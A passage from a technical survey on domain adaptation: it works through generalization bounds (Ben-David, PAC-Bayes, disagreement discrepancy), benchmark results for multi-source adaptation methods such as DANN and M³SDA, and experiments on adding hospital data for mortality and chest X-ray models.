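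### How many labelled examples a guarantee needs

Ranking sources requires only the relative size of the terms, but a guarantee depends on their actual values. Random guessing has an error of 0.5, so a bound above that is of little use even when it is below 1. With every example weighted equally (W = 1), the sampling term of Theorem 4, as the appendix of the 2010 paper proves it, falls below 0.5 only when

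m > 64 · ( 2d ln(2(m + 1)) + ln(4/δ) ).

For the linear review classifier, d is 1,601. With δ = 0.05 and m = 3.2 million, the logarithm is 15.7 and the right-hand side is also about 3.2 million, so about 3.2 million labelled reviews are required.

| Labelled examples | Sampling term |
|---|---|
| 6,400 (all four Amazon sources) | 8.7 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 |
| 1 million | 0.86 |
| 3.2 million | 0.50 |
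| 98 million | 0.10 |

The four Amazon sources together supply one five-hundredth of the 3.2 million examples required. Unequal weights raise the requirement roughly in proportion to W. Giving each of the three users in the spam example a weight of one third makes W about 3.1, and the provider would need 10.7 million marked messages in the same proportions. The smaller expressions in the body of the 2010 paper, which the proofs do not support, would require only about 163,000 examples for Theorem 4 and 727,000 for Theorem 5.

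More labelled reviews would not make the Amazon guarantee useful. Because ζ is at most half the divergence, the empirical divergence from apparel is at least 0.67 for kitchen goods and 1.56 for books. Theorem 4 adds the weighted average of these divergences to the bound. If the samples represent their product types well, the bound stays above 0.67 for any source weights and any number of source reviews. The mixture divergence in Theorem 5 could be smaller, but the experiment did not measure it.

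### Guarantees for neural networks

Neural networks have many more parameters than this linear classifier, so the VC dimension is an even worse measure for them. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) asked whether any existing bound could certify a network on a new domain. They surveyed 25 bounds and found that none of the original papers had computed its whole bound on data. They ruled out the Ben-David bound without computing it, because λ requires target labels and the divergence is intractable for networks. They ruled out most of the others for similar reasons.

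They therefore computed four bounds of a different type, called PAC-Bayes bounds. Such a bound applies to a probability distribution over classifiers, the posterior ρ, and limits the average error of a classifier drawn from it. The VC dimension gives way to the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π) between the posterior and a prior distribution π, which must not depend on the data used to evaluate the bound. For a single domain with m examples and any fixed γ between 0 and 1, the average error of classifiers drawn from ρ is at most

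(average training error)/γ + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2γ(1 − γ)m ).

For a network, π and ρ can be normal distributions of equal variance centred on the weights before and after training. KL(ρ‖π) is then the squared distance between the two sets of weights divided by twice the variance, so the bound grows as the weights move further from their starting values.

The four bounds handle the change of domain in different ways:

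- The additive bound adds the change in how often two classifiers drawn from ρ disagree, and a term that requires target labels.
- The multiplicative bound multiplies a measure of source error by the largest ratio of target to source density.
- The importance-weighting bound weights each source example by its own density ratio, and multiplies the KL term by the largest ratio.
- The MMD bound adds the maximum mean discrepancy between source and target inputs.

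The additive bound is the closest relative of the Ben-David bound. It goes back to work by Germain and co-authors, who improved it in Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*. Let d_S and d_T be the probabilities that two classifiers drawn independently from ρ disagree on a source input and on a target input, and let e_S and e_T be the probabilities that both are wrong. A classifier is wrong either together with the other one or alone, so with two labels its average error is e + d/2. Subtracting this expression for the source from the one for the target gives

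(average target error) ≤ (average source error) + ½|d_T − d_S| + |e_T − e_S|.

|d_T − d_S| is never more than half the HΔH-divergence, because it averages over pairs of classifiers while the HΔH-divergence takes the worst pair. In the five-band example, suppose ρ gives equal probability to the thresholds 0.2 and 0.4, and both users regard every message from 0.2 upwards as spam. Two classifiers drawn from ρ differ half the time and then disagree on the second band, so d_S is 0.1 and d_T is 0.2. The average source error is 0.1, ½|d_T − d_S| is 0.05 and |e_T − e_S| is 0.05, so the limit is 0.2, which equals the average target error. Like λ, |e_T − e_S| is unknown without target labels.

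Breitholtz and Johansson built two tasks in which covariate shift holds and every kind of target image also occurs in the source. The first uses handwritten digits on plain backgrounds (MNIST) and the same digits on coloured patches (MNIST-M), and the classifier must tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The source contains 1/12 of the MNIST-M zeros, 2/12 of the ones and so on, with the proportions reversed for MNIST, and the target contains the remaining images. The largest density ratio is 11, for the MNIST-M zeros. The second task is to recognise chest X-rays without any finding. Its source is the CheXpert collection plus a fifth of ChestX-ray14, and its target is the other 89,696 ChestX-ray14 images. The largest density ratio is again about 11. In both tasks the source mixes two collections, but the bounds treat it as one domain.

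The experiments used three networks: a version of LeNet-5 (a small image network), a fully connected network, and the much larger ResNet50. The fully connected network has about 977,000 parameters. If its VC dimension were no larger than that, the sampling term of Theorem 4 would fall below 0.5 at 2.8 billion labelled images, but the known lower bounds on the VC dimension of such networks grow faster than the number of parameters.

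With a prior that did not depend on any data, all four bounds were above 1 on both tasks. The KL term accounted for much of this, because a few passes over the data move a network's weights far from any starting point chosen without data. In the multiplicative and importance-weighting bounds, the density ratio multiplies the KL term. For example, with γ = ½, 50,000 images and a KL divergence of 1,000, the KL term is 0.04 in a single domain and 0.44 when multiplied by a density ratio of 11. The MMD bound has no such multiplier, but the discrepancy between the raw images was large, and training the classifier cannot reduce it.

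Some of the bounds became non-vacuous when Breitholtz and Johansson used part of the data to choose the prior. They trained the network for one pass on a fraction of the source examples, for instance 30 per cent, and centred the prior on the resulting weights. They then continued training on all the source data for five passes and evaluated the bound only on the examples that had not influenced the prior. Because the prior was close to the trained network, the KL term was much smaller. Using too much of the data for the prior made the bounds worse again, because fewer examples remained for the evaluation.

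The additive bound was then the tightest on both tasks, but it used target labels. When the KL term was small, the unobservable part could make up much of the bound's value. The importance-weighting bound was a close second and the tightest that a learner could compute without target labels, partly because the tasks suit it. If the weights are exact and covariate shift holds, the weighted source error equals the target error on average, and only sampling effects remain.

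Breitholtz and Johansson knew the density ratios from how they had mixed the data, but a provider would usually have to estimate them. In many standard tests, the source contains nothing like the target images, so some ratios are infinite. The guarantee also applies to networks drawn at random from ρ, not to the single network a provider would use. The bounds were little help in deciding when to stop training, because they were usually lowest at a different point from the target error. Networks with lower bounds tended to have lower target errors, but three networks are too few to establish a pattern.

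### Bounds for one trained classifier

A different way to tighten the guarantee is to give up covering every classifier in H. In Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, the bound applies only to the network h that the learner has already trained. For another classifier h′, they define

Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′),

the disagreement of h and h′ on the target minus their disagreement on the source. If all domains share a labelling rule y*, then ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y*) exactly. The rule y* is unknown on the target, so they train a "critic" h′ to agree with h on the source and disagree with it on the target as much as possible. They assume that the critic does at least as badly by h as the truth does, in the sense that Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′). With n_S labelled source examples and n_T unlabelled target examples held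 out from training, it follows with probability at least 1 − δ that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T) ).

The largest value of Δ(h, h′) over all critics is the discrepancy for a single trained classifier, described in the section on distances. The sampling term for Δ(h, h′) contains no VC dimension because h and h′ are fixed before the learner sees the held-out data. This term is 0.034 with 10,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.01, while the sampling term of Theorem 4 for the linear review classifier is 7.1 with 10,000 labelled examples.

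Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image collections, including satellite and medical images, with networks pretrained on ImageNet photos. The critics were linear classifiers that used either the network's internal features or only its output scores. The table gives the average gap between predicted and true error, and the share of cases in which the true error did not exceed the prediction. It lists adversarial training methods, which learn features on which source and target look alike, separately. The last row shows an earlier method that estimates accuracy from the network's confidence and is not designed to give an upper limit on the error.

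| Method | Gap, other training | Valid | Gap, adversarial training | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 0.28 | 100% | 0.19 | 100% |
| Critic on output scores | 0.15 | 98.9% | 0.09 | 75% |
| Critic on output scores, no sampling term | 0.08 | 75.6% | 0.06 | 41.7% |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.07 | 30% | 0.08 | 18.3% |

A limit that is 15 percentage points too high on average is loose, but it is informative where the classical bounds are vacuous. The failures under adversarial training occur because the training suppresses features that distinguish the source from the target. A critic that disagrees with h on the target but not on the source relies on those features, and can also tell the two domains apart with an accuracy of (1 + Δ)/2. When they are suppressed, the critic finds little disagreement even if the target error is high. A small distance is therefore weaker evidence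 of a low target error when the network was trained to make that distance small.

The bound depends entirely on the assumption about the critic, which Rosenfeld and Garg point out is equivalent to the bound itself apart from sampling error. The evidence for the assumption is therefore the record of cases in which it held. The interleaved scores from the impossibility proof show how it can fail. Suppose h flags nothing and the critics are threshold filters. With 1,000 scores per user, each critic's rate of disagreement with h is at most 0.001 higher on the target than on the source, so the limit on the target error is 0.001 plus the sampling term. This limit holds for the agreeing user but fails for the disagreeing user, for whom the error is 1. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that real labelling rules are rarely so contrived, and that if every simple rule consistent with the source labels implies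 a low target error, the error is more likely to be low than the true rule is to be very complicated.

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, modified the method to give tighter bounds when the domains overlap. Where source and target inputs look alike, the critic is trained both to agree and to disagree with h. This conflict makes training unstable and can produce a critic that disagrees with h more than necessary. Mishra and Liu therefore train a classifier to tell the domains apart and multiply each target example's disagreement loss by the classifier's probability that the example comes from the target. An input that is equally likely to come from either domain then counts half as much as one that is clearly from the target. They must also assume that, in the overlapping region, h disagrees with the true rule no more on the target than on the source. On several real data sets, they report bounds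 that are tighter than Rosenfeld and Garg's and still reliable.

Mishra and Liu also derive a version for domains with different labelling rules, in which y* becomes the classifier with the lowest joint error:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y*) + λ.

This brings back the joint error, which they set to zero in practice by assuming that all users share a labelling rule. If a new user labels 20 per cent of messages differently from the source user, the true error can exceed the computed limit by up to 20 percentage points.

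## Benchmark tests of training methods derived from the bound

The Ben-David bound can guide the training of a network as well as the choice of sources. A neural network first turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and then classifies the features. Let g be the map from inputs to features and h the classifier that uses them. Applied to the features, the one-source bound is

ε_T(h∘g) ≤ ε_S(h∘g) + ½ d_HΔH(g(D_S), g(D_T)) + λ_g,

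where g(D) is the distribution of the features and λ_g is the lowest joint error of any classifier that uses only these features. The usual recipe trains g and h to make the first two terms small and ignores the third.

The distance can be estimated from how well a classifier tells the domains apart, so the method adds a second network, the domain classifier. This network is trained to tell source features from target features, while g is trained to make it fail. In the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of Ganin and colleagues, a "gradient reversal" layer connects the two. It passes the features on unchanged but flips the sign of the training signal on the way back, so g changes in the direction that makes the domain classifier worse. Removing the domain classifier would leave ordinary training on the source. The labels are also needed, because otherwise g could give every message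 the same features, which no domain classifier can separate and no filter can use.

### Training against the worst source

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Learning*, extended DANN to several sources. They start from a bound without source weights:

ε_T(h) ≤ maxⱼ εⱼ(h) + ½ maxⱼ d_HΔH(Dⱼ, D_T) + min over h′ in H of { ε_T(h′) + maxⱼ εⱼ(h′) }.

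Each step of training then works as follows:

1. Draw equally large batches of labelled examples from every source and of unlabelled examples from the target.
2. Give each source j a score eⱼ, its classification error minus the error of a domain classifier that separates it from the target. The score is high if the network labels the source badly or if the source is easy to tell from the target.
3. In the "hard" version, update the network using only the source with the highest score. In the "smooth" version, use all sources, with weights proportional to exp(γeⱼ) for a constant γ.

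Suppose three sources have classification errors of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20, and the domain classifiers' errors are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05. Subtracting the second set from the first gives scores of −0.35, −0.25 and 0.15. With γ = 1, the weights are 0.27, 0.29 and 0.44, so the most distant source gets the most weight. Theorem 4 and Domain Aggregation Networks give more weight to the nearest sources instead. The difference comes from the maximum in the bound, which falls only if the worst source improves. Giving that source the most weight makes sense if better features can bring it closer to the target, but otherwise the least useful source has the most influence on training.

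Zhao and colleagues conclude from their bound that adding sources does not always help. Adding a source with the same number of examples as the others never lowers this bound, because the maximums cannot fall and the sampling terms depend on the number of examples per source and grow slightly with the number of sources. The bound therefore cannot explain why several sources would ever be better than one, whereas the sampling term in Theorem 4 falls as the total sample grows.

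### Digits and traffic cameras

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on four collections of digit images: MNIST, MNIST-M, house numbers and computer-generated digits. Each of the first three served as the target in turn, with 20,000 labelled images from each of the other three. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | MNIST | MNIST-M | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single source | 96.4 | 51.9 | 81.4 |
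| Best single source, DANN | 96.7 | 59.1 | 81.8 |
| All sources pooled | 93.8 | 56.1 | 77.1 |
| All sources pooled, DANN | 92.5 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| All sources adapted, smooth version | 97.9 | 68.7 | 81.6 |
| Labelled target images | 98.7 | 90.1 | 89.8 |

Pooling did worse than the best single source on two of the three targets, and the new method beat pooling on all three, by 4 to 13 percentage points. The new method beat the best single source with DANN by 9.6 points on MNIST-M and 1.2 on MNIST, and trailed it by 0.2 on house numbers. But the best single source was chosen by accuracy on the target's test images, so a learner without target labels could not have picked it reliably. The differences were smaller on Amazon reviews. With kitchen appliances as the target, all methods were within about two points of each other, and DANN on the pooled sources was slightly ahead of the new method.

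In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues counted vehicles in images from city cameras. This experiment comes closer to testing whether the distance can guide the choice of sources. They ranked seven source cameras by proxy A-distance from a target camera and added them from nearest to farthest. The table shows the average counting error per image. A typical image contains about 20 vehicles.

| Source cameras | Target A, adapted | Target A, no adaptation | Target B, adapted | Target B, no adaptation |
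|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.71 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.55 | 1.87 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.55 | 1.85 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 1.79 | 1.60 | 2.05 |
| 6 | 1.29 | 1.75 | 1.46 | 2.28 |
| 7 | 1.30 | 1.76 | 1.51 | 1.73 |

With adaptation, the error fell by 30 per cent for target A as the number of cameras rose from two to five, and by 38 per cent for target B as it rose from two to six. With more cameras, the error then rose by 9 per cent for A and 3 per cent for B. Theorem 4 suggests this pattern, in which near sources help and distant ones eventually do not. However, the rises are small and there are only two targets. Without adaptation, the most distant camera gave target B its lowest error.

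### Moment matching and DomainNet

Adversarial training sets two networks against each other, which can be unstable. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) replaced the domain classifier with a direct comparison of averages. Its method, M³SDA, computes the average of each feature and of its square in every domain, then penalises differences in these averages between each source and the target and between each pair of sources. Each source has its own classifier on the shared features, and the classifiers vote on target images.

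Peng and colleagues justify this with a version of Theorem 4 that replaces the HΔH-divergence with differences between moments, such as the averages of features and of their squares and products. The theorem requires moments up to some unspecified order, but the method matches only the first two. Two domains can agree on both and still have a large HΔH-divergence. Suppose a feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability in the source, while in the target it is 0 with probability ¾ and −2 or 2 with probability ⅛ each. The average is 0 and the average square is 1 in both domains, yet the HΔH-divergence for threshold classifiers is 1.5.

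They also built DomainNet because existing benchmarks had become too easy or had few categories. It has about 0.6 million images in 345 categories and six styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings from an online game, photographs and sketches. The images for five of the styles came from search results, and twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours removing the wrong ones. In each test, one style is the target and the other five are sources. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

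| Training | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Quick drawings | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single source, AlexNet | 39.6 | 8.2 | 33.9 | 11.8 | 41.6 | 23.1 | 26.4 |
| Best single source, ResNet-101 | 48.4 | 22.2 | 49.4 | 11.1 | 54.5 | 41.0 | 37.8 |
| All sources pooled | 47.6 | 13.0 | 38.1 | 13.3 | 51.9 | 33.7 | 32.9 |
| M³SDA, equal vote | 57.0 | 22.1 | 50.5 | 4.4 | 62.0 | 48.5 | 40.8 |
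| M³SDA-β | 58.6 | 26.0 | 52.3 | 6.3 | 62.7 | 49.5 | 42.6 |
| Labelled target images, ResNet-101 | 69.3 | 34.5 | 66.3 | 66.8 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 63.0 |

M³SDA-β, a variant designed to align labels as well, scores 9.7 points above pooling, but part of that lead probably comes from a better network. The pooled score seems to come from AlexNet, an older and smaller network, while M³SDA appears to use ResNet-101. Without any adaptation, switching from AlexNet to ResNet-101 raised the best single-source score by 11.4 points, to within 4.8 points of M³SDA-β. Peng and colleagues give no score for unadapted pooling with ResNet-101, which would be the fairest comparison. Their digit tests used the same network throughout, and the average score over five targets was 80.3 per cent for pooling, 83.6 for DANN on the pooled sources and 87.7 for M³SDA-β.

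The standard version of M³SDA weights each source's vote by how accurately a model trained on that source alone labels the target. Calculating these weights requires target labels, which the learner is not supposed to have. Giving the sources equal votes lowers average accuracy only from 41.5 to 40.8 per cent.

With quick drawings as the target, M³SDA-β reached 6.3 per cent accuracy, less than half that of plain training on the pooled sources. Training on labelled drawings gave 66.8 per cent. DANN also did slightly worse than plain pooled training on five of the six targets. Matching the features more closely evidently does not always lower the target error.

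### The joint error of learned features

The Ben-David bound holds for features fixed in advance, so training cannot change the joint error. When the network learns its features, the joint error λ_g changes with them and can rise while the bound's other two terms fall. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which λ_g rises from 0 to 1.

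In the spam filter example, suppose each message has a score. The source user's scores are uniform between −1 and 0, and this user regards messages scoring above −½ as spam. The new user's scores are uniform between 1 and 2, and this user regards messages scoring below 1½ as spam. A filter that flags every score between −½ and 1½ makes no errors for either user.

Now let g add 1 to negative scores and subtract 1 from positive ones. Both users' features are then uniform between 0 and 1, so no classifier can tell which user a feature came from. But the source user's spam lies above ½ and the new user's lies below it. At every feature value, a filter is right for one user and wrong for the other, so its two errors add up to 1, and lowering the source error raises the target error by the same amount.

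A map g that adds 1 to each source score and replaces each target score x with 2 − x would have worked, because the features again match exactly and both users' spam lies above ½. The table compares filters that flag one interval of values and make no errors on the source.

| Features | Source error | Half the distance | Joint error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
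| Target scores shifted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Target scores mirrored | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shifting the scores leaves the bound at 1 because the distance falls by 1 and the joint error rises by 1. The learner can estimate the distance but not the joint error. The measurable terms are the same for the shifted and the mirrored scores, so training on them gives no basis for choosing the map that works. This is the learned-feature counterpart of the impossibility proofs for fixed features.

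### Different label frequencies

The failure is unavoidable when the label frequencies differ between domains. Zhao and colleagues measure such differences with the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which lies between 0 and 1. Their argument has three steps:

1. The network computes its predictions from the features, so the predicted labels in the two domains are at most as far apart as the features.
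2. In each domain, the distance between the true and the predicted label frequencies is at most the square root of the error.
3. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two domains' true label frequencies is at most d_JS(features) + √ε_S + √ε_T.

If the labels are further apart than the features, it follows that

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ ( d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features) )².

Suppose half of the source user's mail is spam but only 10 per cent of the new user's is. With perfectly matched features, the theorem gives a lower limit of 0.07 on the sum of the two errors, but a simpler argument gives 0.4. Since the features have the same distribution in both inboxes, the filter flags the same share p of each. Its source error is at least |p − 0.5| and its target error is at least |p − 0.1|, so the sum is at least 0.4. A filter that is perfect on the source is therefore wrong on at least 40 per cent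 of the new user's mail.

With several sources, matching each one to the target can make a good classifier impossible. In the height example, where women and men are the two sources, making each source indistinguishable from the target also makes women and men indistinguishable from each other. Every classifier then has a target error of ½, compared with 0.16 for the best threshold on the original heights. Both multi-source methods above compare the target with each source separately, so their distance terms encourage this collapse, although their classification losses discourage it.

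Zhao and colleagues also saw target accuracy decline in practice when they trained DANN to transfer between MNIST, USPS and house numbers, whose label frequencies differ. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. Someone without target labels would not be able to tell when to stop training.

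They propose replacing the joint error in the bound with the average difference between the two labelling functions, and conclude that under covariate shift, matched inputs and a low source error are enough. The interleaved scores from the impossibility proof show that this cannot be true for every class H. The lemma behind the new bound covers only functions in H, so the labelling functions must belong to H.

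### Lost information and missing overlap

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) independently reached similar conclusions in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. They point out that a classifier restricted to certain features is still a member of the full class H, so restricting the features leaves fewer classifiers to choose from. This can only lower the distance and raise the joint error.

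Their example satisfies covariate shift. Every message has a sender score and a wording score, both between −1 and 1, and is spam exactly when the wording score is positive. The two scores always have opposite signs in the source inbox and the same sign in the target inbox. Each score on its own has the same distribution in both inboxes and predicts the source labels perfectly. A network that keeps only the wording score has a target error of 0, but one that keeps only the sender score learns that a negative score means spam and has a target error of 1.

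Discarding the wording score breaks covariate shift, because messages with the same sender score now have different labels in the two inboxes. Johansson and colleagues therefore propose a bound with a separate term for lost information:

ε_T(h∘g) ≤ (reweighted source error) + s + η.

The first term weights source examples by the ratio of target to source density wherever the source density is above a chosen cut-off. The second, s, is the probability by which the target exceeds the source where the source density is below the cut-off. The third, η, is the extra target error caused by the same features having different labels in the two domains. It is 0 if one can recover the input from the features, and otherwise it is unknown without target labels. In the example with the sender score, the first two terms are 0 and η is 1.

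Unlike s, the distance penalises the source for containing extra kinds of mail. To test whether such a penalty matters, Johansson and colleagues used MNIST as the source and removed some of the digits from the target. The source covers everything in the target, so ordinary source training should work well. DANN did steadily worse as they removed more digits. With MNIST-M as the target, it helped when they removed few digits but was no better than source training once they removed many. If the digits 0, 1 and 2 are missing from the target and the features match perfectly, the source and target errors must add up to about 0.3 or more, because the network must predict those digits equally often in both domains.

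DANN's features still contained the information needed to recognise the target digits. When Johansson and colleagues kept those features and retrained only the final classifier on target labels, it did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target. The problem was more like that of the shifted scores, where the features separate the classes within each domain but put the target's classes where the source has different ones.

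### Aligning labels, and a harmful source

MNIST-M images are in colour and never occur in MNIST, so reweighting cannot help, but Johansson and colleagues cite earlier work in which feature matching raised accuracy from above 55 per cent to above 80 per cent. Features that suit both domains evidently exist in this case, and training finds them often enough to be useful.

The main fix is to align labels as well as features. M³SDA-β does this with two classifiers per source. It first trains all the classifiers on the labelled sources. It then holds the features fixed and trains the two classifiers in each pair to disagree as much as possible on target images while staying accurate on their source. Finally, it holds the classifiers fixed and changes the features until the pairs agree, which moves target images away from the boundaries between classes. M³SDA-β raised the DomainNet average by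 only 1.1 points, and it would not detect the shifted scores, where both classifiers can agree and be wrong.

Johansson and colleagues suggest two other fixes. The first requires the network to be able to reconstruct the input from its features, which limits the loss of information. But features that preserve all the information cannot make the domains overlap more, so this requirement also limits how much adaptation can help. The second penalises differences between the domains only where target examples are common and source examples are rare.

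*Unsupervised Multi-source Domain Adaptation Without Access to Source Data* (Ahmed, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2021) adapts trained networks, one per source, without matching source and target features. The method keeps each network's final classifier fixed. Using only unlabelled target images, it adjusts the features and one weight per network to make the combined prediction confident for each image, spread the predictions evenly over the labels, and make them agree with clusters in the data. The table gives accuracy in per cent with the other four digit collections, or the other five DomainNet styles, as sources.

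| Method | MNIST-M | House numbers | DomainNet average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single source, no adaptation | 21.3 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| Worst single source, adapted | 44.5 | 29.5 | 7.0 |
| Best single source, adapted | 94.0 | 83.5 | 44.5 |
| Equal vote of adapted networks | 90.4 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Learned weights | 93.0 | 82.6 | 45.9 |

USPS is the worst source for MNIST-M. A network trained on USPS alone labels 21.3 per cent of MNIST-M images correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. The method of Ahmed and colleagues, which learns a weight for each source, reaches 93.0 per cent with USPS among the four sources and 94.5 per cent without it. The learned weights therefore remove most, but not all, of the harm from including USPS. They matter much more on house numbers, because an equal vote there scores 25 points below the best single source. On DomainNet they do slightly worse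 than an equal vote.

The preference for evenly spread predictions suits benchmarks in which every label is about equally common. For a new user whose mail is 10 per cent spam, it would push the filter to flag half of the mail. Feature matching has the same weakness when label frequencies differ between domains.

These scores date from 2017 to 2021, and networks have improved greatly since then. In later tests by Zhang and colleagues, unweighted pooling did better on DomainNet than every adaptation method here, but it used a different network and a few labelled target images. Those tests compared source weights rather than feature matching, so they don't show whether adversarial or moment-matching training still beats plain pooling when both start from a current pretrained model.

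## Results of adding real data sources: hospital records and language-model text

A benchmark fixes the sources in advance, but a hospital or company training a model must decide whether to add each dataset. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this decision for a hospital that has used all its own records and can add records from other hospitals.

### Intensive-care records

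The hospital experiment used the eICU database, which covers 200,859 intensive-care stays at 208 US hospitals. It used 1,500 stays for training and 400 for testing from each of the 12 hospitals with the most records. The task was to predict which patients would die. The measure of performance was the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

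Adding 1,500 records from a second hospital sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. With logistic regression, a linear method, records from hospital 443 raised the AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 and lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420. Both hospitals received the same extra records, so the sampling term of the bound fell by about 29 per cent for both. They differ in the distance, the joint error and how hard their patients are to predict.

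Some of the harm may come from Shen and colleagues counting every record equally, rather than from the added records themselves. The best weights under Theorem 4 never make the bound worse than leaving a source out, but equal weights can. When the two hospitals supply the same number of records, the best weights lower the bound if the second hospital's gap is below √(C/m_T), while equal weights lower it only if the gap is below 0.59 times that value.

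At hospital 73, a model trained on 1,500 records from hospital 199 had an AUC 0.06 higher than one trained on hospital 73's own records. The bound does not account for this result. It is never lower for source examples than for the same number of target examples, because the target's gap from itself is zero. A likely reason for the result is that only 1.9 per cent of patients at hospital 73 died, compared with 5 to 10 per cent elsewhere. A training set of 1,500 records therefore contains about 29 deaths if it comes from hospital 73 and 75 to 150 if it comes from another hospital. The bound's sampling term does not reflect this difference because it uses the number of records, not the number of deaths. The bound also limits the error rate, which is a poor measure here because a model that predicts survival for everyone at hospital 73 has an error of only 1.9 per cent but an AUC of 0.5.

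### Choosing hospitals by distance

To choose hospitals without training a model on each combination, Shen and colleagues trained a logistic classifier to tell a candidate hospital's records from the target's. They scored the candidate by the average probability the classifier gave that its records came from the candidate rather than the target. The score is about 0.5 if the two hospitals look alike and close to 1 if they are easy to separate, so it is related to the proxy A-distance.

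Across the 132 ordered pairs of hospitals, the score correlated at −0.30 with the change in AUC when a model trained at one hospital was used at the other. If the two quantities were jointly normal, the score would rank two random hospital pairs correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Differences in patients' age, sex and race did not correlate significantly with the change in AUC. Adding deaths to the classifier's inputs did not change the score's correlation, but a single label among many features can hardly affect such a classifier, so this does not show that the hospitals' labelling rules agree.

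These correlations concern replacing the target's data, not adding to it. The two effects are related, with a correlation of 0.47 between them, so the score is an indirect guide to which hospital to add. Shen and colleagues tested it directly by adding three hospitals at a time. The table gives the AUC at hospital 199 with logistic regression. (The paper's text attributes both 0.855 and 0.826 to the worst three hospitals, but the first figure belongs to the best three.)

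| Training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 only | 0.842 |
| With the three nearest hospitals | 0.855 |
| With a mixture of all other hospitals | 0.842 |
| With the three farthest hospitals | 0.826 |

This order matches the one the bound suggests, and it was the same at hospital 443. But the two tests are not independent, because the three nearest hospitals were 167, 300 and 458 in both, and hospitals 73 and 252 were always among the three farthest. Choosing by score may therefore have favored hospitals whose records are useful for any target, and avoided one with very few deaths, rather than matching hospitals to a particular target.

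With an LSTM, a type of neural network, adding data from even the three farthest hospitals slightly improved the result at hospital 443. This agrees with the weight rule, under which a richer class of models can benefit more from a distant source.

Shen and colleagues attribute the losses to the training set drifting from its target as it grows. For the family of divergences they consider, which includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a mixture is never farther from the target than the weighted average of its parts. Let c be the difference between that average and the mixture's divergence. If a new source makes up a fraction w of the enlarged training set, adding it moves the training data away from the target whenever the source's divergence exceeds that of the enlarged set by at least c/w. The sources' differences partly cancel, and c measures by how much. This cancellation also gives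 the mixture theorem its advantage over the pairwise one. A hospital that starts with only its own records has a divergence of zero, so adding data from any hospital with a different distribution increases it. The AUC can still rise, as it did at hospital 243, if the larger sample improves it more than the drift lowers it.

A higher AUC did not always mean better predictions for every group of patients. Adding data from the three nearest hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 0.583 to 0.833 at hospital 443, but lowered it from 0.750 to 0.500 at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues think small group sizes explain the drop.

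### Chest X-rays and hospital identity

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, judged models mainly by their performance on the worst-served group. They trained networks to recognise one finding at a time, using four public collections of chest X-rays, each from a different hospital or hospital system. The collections differ greatly in how common each disease is.

| Collection | X-rays | Pneumonia | Enlarged heart | Oedema |
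|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 243,000 | 6.8% | 17.1% | 11.8% |
| CheXpert | 192,000 | 2.4% | 12.4% | 26.0% |
| NIH | 113,000 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| PadChest | 100,000 | 4.8% | 9.2% | 1.2% |

For each task, Compton and colleagues trained one network on X-rays from a base hospital and another on X-rays from that hospital plus a second one. They tested both networks on new X-rays from the two hospitals, split into four groups (patients with and without the disease at each hospital), and recorded each network's accuracy in its worst group. Twelve ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels gave 108 tasks.

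Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 tasks, or 43 per cent, even though the test included patients from that hospital. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of X-rays fixed, accuracy fell in 51 per cent of tasks. The extra examples therefore prevented a drop in accuracy in about eight tasks, which is the effect the sampling term describes, but they did not make up for the harm in the other tasks that got worse.

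The harm comes from the differing disease rates. Suppose an X-ray shows signs that are five times as common in patients with oedema as in those without it. At the CheXpert rate of 26 per cent, the patient has a 64 per cent chance of having oedema. At the PadChest rate of 1.2 per cent, the chance is only 6 per cent. A network trained on CheXpert alone flags this X-ray wherever it comes from. A network trained on both collections makes fewer mistakes overall if it also recognises the hospital and flags the X-ray only if it comes from CheXpert, but it then misses more PadChest patients with oedema.

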